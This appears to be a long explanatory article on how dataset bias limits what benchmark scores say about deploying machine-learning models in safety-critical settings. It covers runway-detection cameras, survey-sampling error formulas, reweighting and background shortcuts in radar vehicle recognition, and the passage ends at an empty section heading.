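# Dataset bias and benchmark scores as evidence for deploying AI in safety-critical settings

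## What a test score claims and what deployment requires

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a model that recognises runways in photographs, engineers collect many photographs, label each with the right answer, and let an algorithm adjust the model's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels. These settings may number in the millions, and nobody can tell from them how well the model will work, so developers run it on labelled examples and count how often it is right. A benchmark is a set of examples and a scoring rule that a research field has fixed so that different teams can compare their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such tests can measure, describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. New methods now gain acceptance largely by beating the best existing score.

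A score of this kind measures how a model performed on a particular list of examples. The decision to put the model in an aircraft or a hospital depends on how often it will contribute to harm there, and getting from the score to that decision takes several inferences.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives a typical split of 1,000 records for a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan, with 600 for training, 100 for validation and 300 for testing. The algorithm fits the model to the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose among candidate models, and they use the test set only after they have chosen.

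Researchers hold back some data for testing because a flexible model can memorise the data it trains on. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) drew three groups of photographs at random from a single collection and trained a neural network to identify which group each photograph belonged to. The groups differed only by chance, so there was no general pattern to learn. When the groups were small enough, the network still reached 100 percent accuracy on its training photographs, but it got only about 33 percent on new ones, the same as guessing. This failure is called overfitting, and it can't be detected from training data alone.

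The mathematics behind held-out testing is short. Let $P$ be the distribution that produces cases, each a pair of an input $x$ and a right answer $y$, and let the loss $L$ be 1 when the model $f$ is wrong and 0 when it is right. The quantity of interest is the risk, the expected loss on a new case:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

The test error is the average loss over $n$ test items:

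$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If the items are independent draws from $P$ and were not used to build $f$, the test error equals the risk on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. For a model with a true error rate of 5 percent, the error measured on 300 items will typically be within about a percentage point of that rate. The teaching notes *Estimating the risk with a test sample* call independence a "warranty", which no longer holds once the test items influence training or tuning.

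The other assumption is that the training data, the test data and future cases all come from the same distribution $P$. *Validation and Testing*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, states explicitly that training, validation and test sets are drawn independently from one distribution. A textbook can stipulate this, and that future cases come from $P$ as well, but in an engineering project someone has to make it true. Splitting the data at random ensures only that the test set resembles the training set, not that either resembles future cases. If the data include no night landings, the test set won't include any either, and their absence won't lower the score.

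### From a score to a safe landing

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that finds the runway and guides an aircraft towards it. The Zurich company Daedalean built the system and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It flew eighteen approaches on two flights in Florida, and Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a similar detector finds the runway in 99 percent of 10,000 test images. The argument from that score to a decision to land with the detector has four steps.

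| Link | Conclusion for the runway camera | What the conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score on the items | The detector finds the runway in 99 percent of these images | The labels are right, no information about the test images leaked into development, and the scoring rule counts the errors that matter |
| 2. Performance on the target population | It will find the runway in about 99 percent of the images it meets in service | The test images are a fair draw from all the approaches that aircraft will fly, each kind as frequent as in service |
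| 3. Failure rate of the whole system | Detection errors will cause bad guidance on a known fraction of landings | Engineers know how errors cluster, which of them other equipment or the pilot will catch, and what follows when nobody does |
| 4. Comparison with the acceptable risk | That fraction lies below the limit | The limit predates the test, uses the same unit, and lies clear of the uncertainty in the estimate |

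A single percentage score combines different kinds of error, which hides a choice about how much each should count. A detector can miss the runway, or it can report a runway some metres to the left of the real one. A pilot would much rather have the miss, at least if a warning comes with it. In their hazard analysis, Balduzzi and colleagues accordingly treat an unannounced loss of guidance and unannounced wrong guidance as separate failures.

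Drawing conclusions about landings from a score on images is harder, because a camera takes many images on each approach, say 600, and their errors are not independent. A detector that scores 99 percent may miss the runway only in scattered single frames, in which case each gap lasts a fraction of a second and tracking software can bridge it. But the same score is possible if the misses are concentrated in approaches into a low sun, and then one approach in a hundred may have no runway detection at all.

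Extra equipment helps only to the extent that its parts fail independently. In an FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, with one camera on the nose and one on each wing. Fog would blind all three. They conclude that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aerospace use, and that engineers must connect its accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the whole system. That system includes the people who use the model's output. Suresh and Guttag use the term deployment bias for the case where developers evaluate a model as if it acted alone, then hand its output to people who may trust it too much.

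The last comparison needs a common unit. The score is a rate per image, while a safety limit is a rate per landing or per flight hour, usually a very small one, and converting between them requires a system analysis. Research papers rarely attempt any of this. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), a survey of papers from leading computer-vision and language-processing conferences, found that most relied on a handful of evaluation methods and examined a narrow range of model behaviour, out of context. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it leaves the later steps to whoever deploys the model.

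### What dataset bias is

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data collected and the target population, which is all the inputs the deployed model will receive, weighted by how often they occur. This bias invalidates the inference from performance on the test items to performance on that population. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

One source of error in a test score is statistical error, which comes from chance in which items were sampled. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* call test error a good estimate if there is enough data and the data is representative. Adding more items reduces statistical error but does not correct for a collection that has no winter data. DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation, points out that cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same collection in different ways, cannot meaningfully address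 bias in the data on its own.

Distribution shift is a broader term than dataset bias. It covers any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. A biased dataset causes a shift as soon as the model is deployed, but a shift can also occur when the dataset was unbiased, for instance if an airport changes its runway lights a year after the data was collected.

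Social unfairness is also called bias, but it is a separate problem from unrepresentative data, although the two overlap when the cases missing from a dataset are people. Liu and He give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but very unrepresentative of the visual world. Conversely, Suresh and Guttag note that a model can do harm even when developers have sampled and measured the world perfectly, because the world they sampled was unfair.

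### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced the idea to computer vision with an experiment in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took twelve image collections popular in object recognition, drew 1,000 training images from each, and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could not have done much better than one in twelve, or 8 percent. It reached 39 percent, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

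Some of the differences between collections were intended, since some collectors wanted city streets and others wanted countryside. A repeat of the test therefore used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier named the correct source 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often half hidden behind small objects.

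A second experiment produced a more serious result, because it tested whether the differences that make collections recognisable also do harm. Car and person recognisers were trained on each of six collections, tested on all six, and scored by average precision (a measure, out of 100, of how well a recogniser ranks true examples above everything else). For deciding whether an image contains a car, the average score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. For locating the car within the image, the average fell from 72.4 to 44.8.

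A test score reflects both the quality of the model and the difficulty of the test, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that collection's test set, while one trained on PASCAL VOC scored 35.2 on its own. Anyone choosing by those two numbers would take the first, but on the four collections that neither was trained on, they averaged about 28 and 30 respectively. For recognising people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), because some of the other test sets were easier.

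Torralba and Efros also measured the effect of the mismatch. On the PASCAL benchmark, one LabelMe car image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car image as training material, so a modest improvement would take about 50,000 LabelMe images. They judged the datasets of the day "better than nothing, but not by much" as training material for real-world use. They acknowledge that they could only compare datasets with one another, because measuring bias against the real world would require a dataset that represents it, and that dataset could be biased too.

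### The main kinds

One of the four likely causes they named is selection bias, which concerns which scenes get into the collection. According to figures that Suresh and Guttag cite, about 45 percent of ImageNet's images come from the United States and only 1 percent from China. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do markedly worse on some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.

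Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. An image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. The Daedalean camera has a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures can be darker than what the pilot sees. A test set of ordinary aerial photographs would misrepresent those pictures, however many airports it covered.

Negative-set bias can arise when a dataset's counterexamples, which define what an object is not, are too few or too easy to tell apart from it. If every boat in a collection floats on water and few pictures show water without boats, a classifier can score well by detecting water. Torralba and Efros tested for this bias by evaluating each car detector on its own collection's cars and on counterexamples pooled from all six collections. The score of the detector trained on SUN09 fell from 67.6 to 53.8, while that of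 the detector trained on ImageNet, which has more varied counterexamples, did not fall. For a runway detector, the important counterexamples would be straight roads, canals and taxiways.

Label bias arises when categories are vague and annotators interpret them differently. For example, one person might label an image "grass" and another might label it "lawn". Similarly, two teams marking runway corners may disagree about whether a paved overrun is part of the runway.

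Data can also become unrepresentative as it ages, a bias the 2011 list omits. Suresh and Guttag give the example of Boston, where data that represented the population thirty years ago will probably not represent it today.

It matters which kind of bias a model has because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack detector misses too many women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are human ratings that are prejudiced against women.

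They also use the term "evaluation bias" for cases where the benchmark itself fails to represent the people or situations on which the model will be used. Their example is commercial face analysis. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 percent of one common benchmark and 4.4 percent of another, and the benchmarks did not reveal that the products performed drastically worse on them. When a group is 4.4 percent of the test set, even a 30 percent error rate on that group lowers the overall score by only 1.3 percentage points. A flawed benchmark also does more widespread damage than a flaw in one model's training data, because every team that competes on the benchmark tunes its work to the same unrepresentative test.

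### Repeats on modern datasets

After 2011 researchers built far larger collections, partly in the hope of escaping these problems. Liu and He reran the naming game on three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which hold between 12 million and a billion web images each. After training on a million images from each collection, a modern network identified the source of new images with 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. Twenty volunteers with machine-learning backgrounds, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4 percent. A network with only 7,000 adjustable settings reached 72.4 percent. Blurring the images, adding noise and distorting the colours lowered the modern network's accuracy only to between 75 and 81 percent, so Liu and He inferred that it was using more than low-level traces such as compression artefacts.

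Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that inference. The three collections differ in typical image size, and shrinking a picture to a common size leaves faint traces of its original size. They fed trained networks computer-generated textures with no content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, each of the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. They then used an algorithm to group the real images by content, without dataset labels, based on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. The groups matched the source collections only 46.95 percent of the time.

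The texture experiment shows convincingly that the networks use image size. The clustering result is weaker evidence that the contents barely differ. Clustering finds the largest divisions among images, such as between animals and buildings. Two collections can contain these in quite different proportions without forming separate clusters. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 features, it reached 66.91 percent, which suggests that some difference in content remains, unless those features still carry traces of size. How much of the 84.7 percent comes from content rather than file handling seems to be an open question.

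The answer makes little difference to a safety argument. A runway detector that relies on traces of one camera's resizing software will fail on images from another camera, just as a detector trained only on Florida runways will fail elsewhere. The cross-dataset test does not depend on the answer either. Liu and He repeated it on six large collections, using a general image-learning task instead of car recognition, and on each collection the model trained on that collection did best.

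## Why a larger test set does not cure a biased one

Adding more images to an unrepresentative test set reduces only its statistical error, not its bias. Pollsters have also hoped that large opinion surveys would overcome bias, and survey statistics has an exact formula for how far size can make up for it.

### An exact formula for the error

An agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a 5 percent survey sample or administrative records covering 80 percent of the population. His paper *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three numbers. Accuracy is an average, so the formula also applies to test scores.

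Suppose a runway detector has $N$ camera frames to process in service, and $n$ of them are in the test set. For frame $j$, let $c_j$ be 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the frame is in the test set and 0 if it isn't. A bar stands for the average over all $N$ frames. The accuracy in service is then $\bar{c}$. The accuracy on the test set is the number of frames both tested and right, divided by the number tested, which is $\overline{sc}/\bar{s}$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

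$$\frac{\overline{sc}}{\bar{s}}-\bar{c}=\frac{\overline{sc}-\bar{s}\,\bar{c}}{\bar{s}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,c)}{\bar{s}}$$

The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ between $s$ and $c$, multiplied by their two standard deviations. Because $s$ is 1 for a fraction $n/N$ of the frames, its average is $n/N$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(n/N)(1-n/N)}$. Dividing the standard deviation by the average leaves $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$, so

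$$\text{test accuracy}-\text{accuracy in service}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $c$. This is algebra, with no assumption about random sampling, and it holds for any test set whose labels are right.

The last factor, $\sigma$, equals $\sqrt{A(1-A)}$ for a detector with accuracy $A$. It is largest when the detector is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. The middle factor depends on the share of the population in the test set and reaches zero only when developers test every frame. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether the frames in the test set tend to be the ones the detector gets right. If the collectors flew mostly in good weather, $\rho$ is positive and the score is too high. If they sought out difficult conditions, $\rho$ is negative and the score is too low. A detector that fails on different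 frames will have a different $\rho$ on the same test set.

Meng shows that random sampling keeps $\rho$ small, though not exactly zero, with $\rho^2$ averaging $1/(N-1)$. When the sample is a small part of the population, substituting this average into the formula gives a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the usual standard error. The population size $N$ cancels. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if someone has stirred the pot, however big the pot is. Without random sampling, $\rho$ is not guaranteed to be that small, and $N$ no longer cancels.

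He also translates the error into an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly drawn items that would give the same expected squared error:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{N-n}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

### A million frames worth four hundred

With a population of 100 million frames, a test set of 1 million, a true accuracy of 95 percent and a correlation of 0.005, the middle factor is $\sqrt{99}$, or 9.95, and $\sigma$ is 0.218. The error is $0.005\times 9.95\times 0.218$, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the test set gives an accuracy of 96.1 percent. A random sample of a million frames would typically be off by about 0.02 points. The effective sample size is 404, meaning that a random sample of only 404 frames would typically have an error as large as the biased test set's.

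Here, a correlation of 0.005 means that the test set includes 1.01 percent of the frames the detector gets right but 0.78 percent of those it gets wrong. It therefore contains about 39,000 errors, where a random test set would contain about 50,000. Although 0.005 looks small, it is over a fifth of the maximum possible with these proportions, which is 0.023 and would occur if the detector got every frame in the test set right.

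The usual 95 percent confidence interval for this score runs from about 96.05 to 96.12 percent. It misses the true value by about fifty standard errors, and nothing in the test results reveals the error. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies his analysis to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. It shows that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if $\rho$ and the sampled fraction stay the same.

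The 0.005 in the runway example comes from Meng, who estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting it in a large online survey. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible US voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people drawn at random. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election later provided the true result. $\rho$ can't be calculated from the sample alone, because every item in it has $s=1$ and a correlation requires $s$ to vary. For a test set of images there is usually no such result to check against, so the 0.005 in the runway example is an illustration rather than a measurement.

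### The case against held-out image tests

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, used Meng's result to argue against judging vision models on held-out images. They conclude that the practice has little statistical foundation, at least when someone must show that a failure rate is below a set limit. In an earlier paper on training data, *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, Tsotsos and Luo (2021) pointed out that ImageNet's 14 million images are 18 orders of magnitude fewer than a lower bound on the number of distinguishable images.

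The 2024 argument starts from how people build image datasets. They choose categories, often set a number of images for each, and fill the categories from search engines or with their own cameras. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. Unlike random sampling, it doesn't give every item a known chance of selection, because the collector takes whatever is found until the category is full. A quota of a thousand dusk approaches, for example, may be filled entirely from the airfield where the test aircraft is based.

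Quota samples can give good estimates if the categories capture what drives selection, selection within each category is close to random, and the true category sizes are known. Items that never get collected must also resemble the ones that do, which nobody can check. Quota sampling has a poor record in surveys. Early comparisons found that well-run quota samples agreed with random ones, but the random samples in those studies had low response rates. Later studies, cited by Goldman and Tsotsos, found that the two methods' results diverged as the random sample's response rate rose.

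With random sampling ruled out for most image tasks, they turn to the error formula. Nobody can measure $\rho$ from the sample, so they use the largest value it can take. For a model with accuracy near one half, that limit is

$$\rho^2\le\frac{n}{N-n}$$

whenever the test set is less than half the population. Substituting it cancels the sample size, and the bound on the root-mean-square error becomes $\sigma$, or up to 50 percentage points. This says nothing useful about the model. They then try a favourable case, with half the population tested and an average $\rho^2$ of 0.01, and get an error of up to 5 points. From this they infer that an error within 5 points requires testing at least half the population. For $10^{20}$ possible images that would be $5\times10^{19}$.

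The inference fails because it holds $\rho$ at 0.1 while the sampled fraction shrinks, which violates their own limit on $\rho$. For a billion images out of $10^{20}$, $\rho$ can't exceed about 0.000003. A correlation of 0.1 at that fraction would put the test score more than a million percentage points from the true value. $\rho$ also isn't a fixed property of a data collection method. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in a dispute about US vaccination surveys, makes the related point that a rise in this correlation does not necessarily mean that the sampling method has changed or that its bias has grown.

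What can plausibly stay the same as a collection grows is the relative chance of selection. In the runway example, a frame the detector gets wrong was about 77 percent as likely to enter the test set as one it gets right. Call this ratio $r$. The expected test accuracy is then

$$\frac{A}{A+r(1-A)}$$

and neither $n$ nor $N$ appears in it. With $A$ at 95 percent the result is 96.1 percent for a test set of any size, as long as the collection method keeps the same ratio. The table gives the consequences for the runway detector.

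| Frames tested | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08 | 1.94 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 306 |
| 10,000 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 391 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 404 |

Most of the benefit of a larger test set comes from the first thousand frames. Testing on half the population is therefore neither necessary for a useful estimate nor enough to remove the bias. A small sample with mild bias can come within 5 points of the true score, while a test on 50 million of the 100 million frames would still be 1.08 points too high. The bias disappears only when the test set includes nearly every frame. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), gives the same intuition that a sample of 99 percent of a population has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased.

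So the headline number in the 2024 paper is wrong, but its weaker claim, that bias does not fall with $n$, still holds and matters more for safety. The 50-point bound is also correct, though too loose to be useful, because a developer who knows nothing about how the images were chosen cannot rule out that the collector picked only images the model gets right. A useful bound requires some knowledge of how the images were selected. Goldman and Tsotsos agree that tests on truly random samples are sound, but they regard such samples as rare exceptions.

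Goldman and Tsotsos propose assessing a model's decision process instead of its accuracy, and keeping the model out of safety-critical use until someone understands why it decides as it does. Inspecting decisions can justify rejecting a model, such as one that still names the vehicle after an engineer has erased it from the picture. It is much weaker grounds for approval, because engineers can inspect decisions only on some set of images, and the reasons they find on sunny ones may not hold in fog. Goldman and Tsotsos raise the same objection to software that detects unfamiliar inputs, since developers also evaluate that software on test sets. Knowing a model's reasons also does not give its failure rate, which they say safety-critical applications require.

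### Random samples of real operation

The number of possible images matters much less than it seems, because the target population is only the frames that a particular fleet will record. Operators can record these frames and draw a random sample from the recordings without listing every possible image.

A test set can also include every case from a set period. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can stand in for a random sample of that hospital's future X-rays. Extending the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

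Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, compared random and non-random selection. They used 68,371 language model responses that the users themselves had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, so they knew the true average. When they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as others, and then analysed the sample as if it were random, the estimate was biased and remained so as the sample grew. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average far less than 95 percent of the time. The correlation between selection and rating was only 0.029 when they sampled 5 percent of the responses.

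In a benchmark of 9,324 questions, 10 percent were drawn at random within each of 34 task types, an average of 27 questions per type. The nominal 95 percent intervals for the task types contained the true accuracy between 93 and 95 percent of the time. The larger biased samples could not give error bars this reliable.

Stratified sampling draws at random within groups, and it suits safety testing because each group can have its own sampling rate. Suppose an operator has millions of frames in clear weather and few in fog. Engineers can label one in a thousand of the clear frames and one in ten of the foggy ones, then count each clear result 1,000 times and each foggy result 10 times. The estimate for the whole operation remains unbiased because the engineers set the selection rates themselves and weight the results to match. The foggy frames are also picked at random, whereas a quota would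 let someone choose them.

Kawano and colleagues also examined prediction-powered inference, a method that reduces the amount of labelling needed. An automatic method estimates the result for every item, and people check a random sample and use its average discrepancy to correct the overall estimate. The typical error per task type fell from 0.082 to 0.074 when the estimates were based on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. It rose to 0.106 when they were based on the answers of a single earlier mathematics model, which was a poor predictor. The correction works only if the checked sample is random, because otherwise the discrepancies in it are biased too.

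All of this requires recordings from the real operation before the model has any authority in it, for example from cameras on aircraft that pilots are flying normally. The list of recordings has to be complete. If the recorder drops out in heavy rain, or annotators discard frames that are too blurred to label, hard cases go missing and $\rho$ turns positive again. Consecutive frames from one approach resemble each other, so engineers should sample whole flights, and the effective sample size is closer to the number of flights than to the number of frames. Even a random sample of last year's flights can't guarantee how the model will perform on a new route next year.

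### Reweighting a test set that already exists

Often the test set is already there and nobody drew it at random. If developers know how common each condition is in service, they can recalculate the score with the right proportions. Statisticians call this post-stratification. Take another invented runway test:

| Condition | Share of frames in service | Share of test set | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
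| Clear | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Low visibility | 10% | 5% | 77% |

The raw score is $0.95\times97+0.05\times77$, or 96 percent. Weighted by the service proportions, it is $0.90\times97+0.10\times77$, or 95 percent. This weighting requires only knowing how often each condition occurs in service, which weather records and flight schedules can supply. That partly answers Goldman and Tsotsos's objection that computer vision has no census of images to weight by.

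Reweighting works only if the test frames within each condition are typical of that condition. Suppose that low visibility in service is half haze, where the detector scores 89 percent, and half dense fog, where it scores 65 percent. The average is 77 percent, as before. But if test crews mostly stayed on the ground in dense fog, haze might make up nine tenths of the low-visibility frames they collected. The measured accuracy in low visibility would then be 86.6 percent and the raw score 96.5. Reweighting would lower the score to 96.0, still about a point above the true 95. Splitting the category into haze and fog would remove the rest of the error, provided somebody had recorded which frames were which. If the crews had collected no fog frames at all, reweighting could not help, because there would be no fog frames to weight.

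Weights also make an estimate less stable, because a few items count for a lot. Software often reports this loss of stability as an effective sample size, using a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. In the haze and fog example, a test set of a million frames would have a Kish size of about 950,000. Meng's measure, which is calculated from the error that remains after weighting, gives an effective size of about 500. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for non-random samples, explains that Kish's number reflects how unequal the weights are and does not measure the selection bias that the weights failed to remove.

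Reweighting works only if selection depends solely on things the developers have recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, simulates a case where this condition fails. Only some patients received the test that establishes the diagnosis, and who received it depended on the model's inputs and on one further factor. The researchers weighted the training examples by the probability of testing, estimated from the inputs alone, and the resulting model was no better than one trained without weights. Reweighting a test score faces the same problem. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces error, but thinks it unlikely that estimated weights for large collections in general will bring $\rho$ down to what random sampling achieves.

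### A worst case when selection is only partly known

Developers who only partly know how their data were selected can still make a pessimistic estimate of a model's loss. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, assume that developers know how some of the variables that drive selection, such as age and income, are distributed in the target population. For the other variables, developers need only averages and variances. The method weights each case by the known variables, as in post-stratification. It then multiplies that weight by a second factor, calculated as if the remaining selection variables took whichever value makes that case most common. The weighted average loss is an upper bound on the loss in the target population.

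The bound is valid if the identified variables account for all the selection and every kind of case in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data. Liu and colleagues tested it on records of 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating biased selection and comparing the bound with the true loss. The bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97 percent of tasks, compared with 82 percent for the estimate from the best reweighting method. On fully synthetic data, the figures were 90 and 50 percent. Liu and colleagues chose tasks where bias did substantial harm, which is a fair way to test a method meant to warn of bias, but the percentages are therefore hard to apply to other settings.

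Even at 97 percent, some bounds fell below the true loss, and these are dangerous in a safety argument because they understate the loss. Small samples and strong selection made such failures more likely, mainly because some kinds of case were missing from the data. Liu and colleagues advise caution about deploying a model in those circumstances until developers can collect more data. Their experiments used medical records with a modest number of mostly yes-or-no variables. The second factor requires an estimate of how common each combination of inputs is, which is far harder for camera images with millions of pixels.

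## When a radar model recognises the background instead of the vehicle

Sampling and reweighting don't account for how a model reached a correct answer. But a model can be correct because it relies on something that happens to appear with the object in the dataset and won't appear with it in deployment. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and relying on it shortcut learning. A standard example is a network that tells huskies from wolves by whether the picture contains snow. Any cue that predicts the labels helps a network in training, and if the test set contains the same cue, it raises the test score too.

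Dataset bias is unusually well documented in radar target recognition. Researchers reported a shortcut in the field's main benchmark in 2004, and much of the field was still using that benchmark twenty years later.

### What a radar chip shows

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it attractive for finding military vehicles. The standard test for software that identifies those vehicles is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images from the 1990s released by the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It covers ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

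Each image, called a chip, is a small square with one vehicle at its centre. The usual chip is 128 pixels wide and each pixel covers about 0.2 metres, so it shows a patch of ground about 26 metres across. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, put the vehicles at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, or a tenth of the chip's area. The vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the radar beam. The rest is clutter, the echo from grass and soil. Clutter looks like random speckle, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that it varies with the height, density and water content of the vegetation.

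In the standard test, researchers train a network on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 chips taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that all the chips of one vehicle type often share a single background. Most of the public images also come from the same location, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ATRNet-STAR*. A test chip therefore often shows a vehicle and background that also appear in the training chips, viewed from almost the same angle. The details that might explain how vehicle types came to be linked to backgrounds are not public.

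Deep networks now score about 99 percent on the MSTAR test. The test images are new and taken from a slightly different angle than the training images, so the scores looked like evidence that the networks had learned to recognise the vehicles. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares dozens of methods on MSTAR and calls it the standard benchmark, but lists serious flaws in it, including that methods can score highly with the vehicle absent and that researchers know the test images in advance. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies in the field still relied on MSTAR.

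### Right answers with the vehicle hidden

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) gave the earliest warnings. Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that they showed several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting identical background clutter in the training and test images, and that they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2017, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues cited the problem when they presented a new dataset in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*. A year later, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified the vehicle correctly more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

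Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole chips and then blacked out parts of the test chips to find out which parts it used. Accuracy was 98 percent on whole chips, 65 percent with the shadow hidden, 33 percent with the clutter hidden and 27 percent with the vehicle hidden. Hiding the clutter therefore reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle.

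The averages combine very different results for different vehicles. For the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, the network got 99 percent of chips right from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, it got 6 percent right from the vehicle alone and 70 percent from the clutter alone. It got 97 percent right for the ZIL-131 truck from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may default to "ZIL" when its classification is uncertain. They also note that the ground near a vehicle can carry real information about it, because some radar energy bounces between the two before returning.

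Li and colleagues turned this kind of test into a single number for each region. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the team members are the target $t$, the shadow $s$ and the clutter $c$, and the winnings $v$ are the network's score for the right vehicle type when it sees only some of them, with noise in place of the rest. The clutter's contribution is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the three regions could be revealed:

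$$\phi_c=\tfrac13\,[v(c)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac16\,[v(t,c)-v(t)]+\tfrac16\,[v(s,c)-v(s)]+\tfrac13\,[v(t,s,c)-v(t,s)]$$

The accuracies from the blacking-out experiment can illustrate the formula. Accuracy was 23 percent with only the clutter visible, 34 percent with only the vehicle and 16 percent with only the shadow. If accuracy on a completely hidden chip is 10 percent, the clutter contributes $13/3+31/6+11/6+65/3$, or 33 points. That is 37.5 percent of the 88 points between guessing and the full score, compared with 47 percent for the vehicle and 15 percent for the shadow. Li and colleagues used a network's internal score instead of its accuracy and got similar shares for A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar: 36 percent for the clutter, 45 percent for the vehicle and 20 percent for the shadow.

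Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, but also the largest clutter share, 50 percent, while the vehicle's share was only 27 percent. AM-CNN scored 97.2 percent, with a vehicle share of 53 percent. Choosing by test score would therefore have selected the network that relied most on clutter.

Li and colleagues also identified part of what the networks were picking up. They calculated how bright each vehicle type was relative to the ground around it, and the pattern across types was much the same in the training and test sets. A network could therefore use the brightness of the ground as a clue to the type.

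### Training a network that never sees the vehicle

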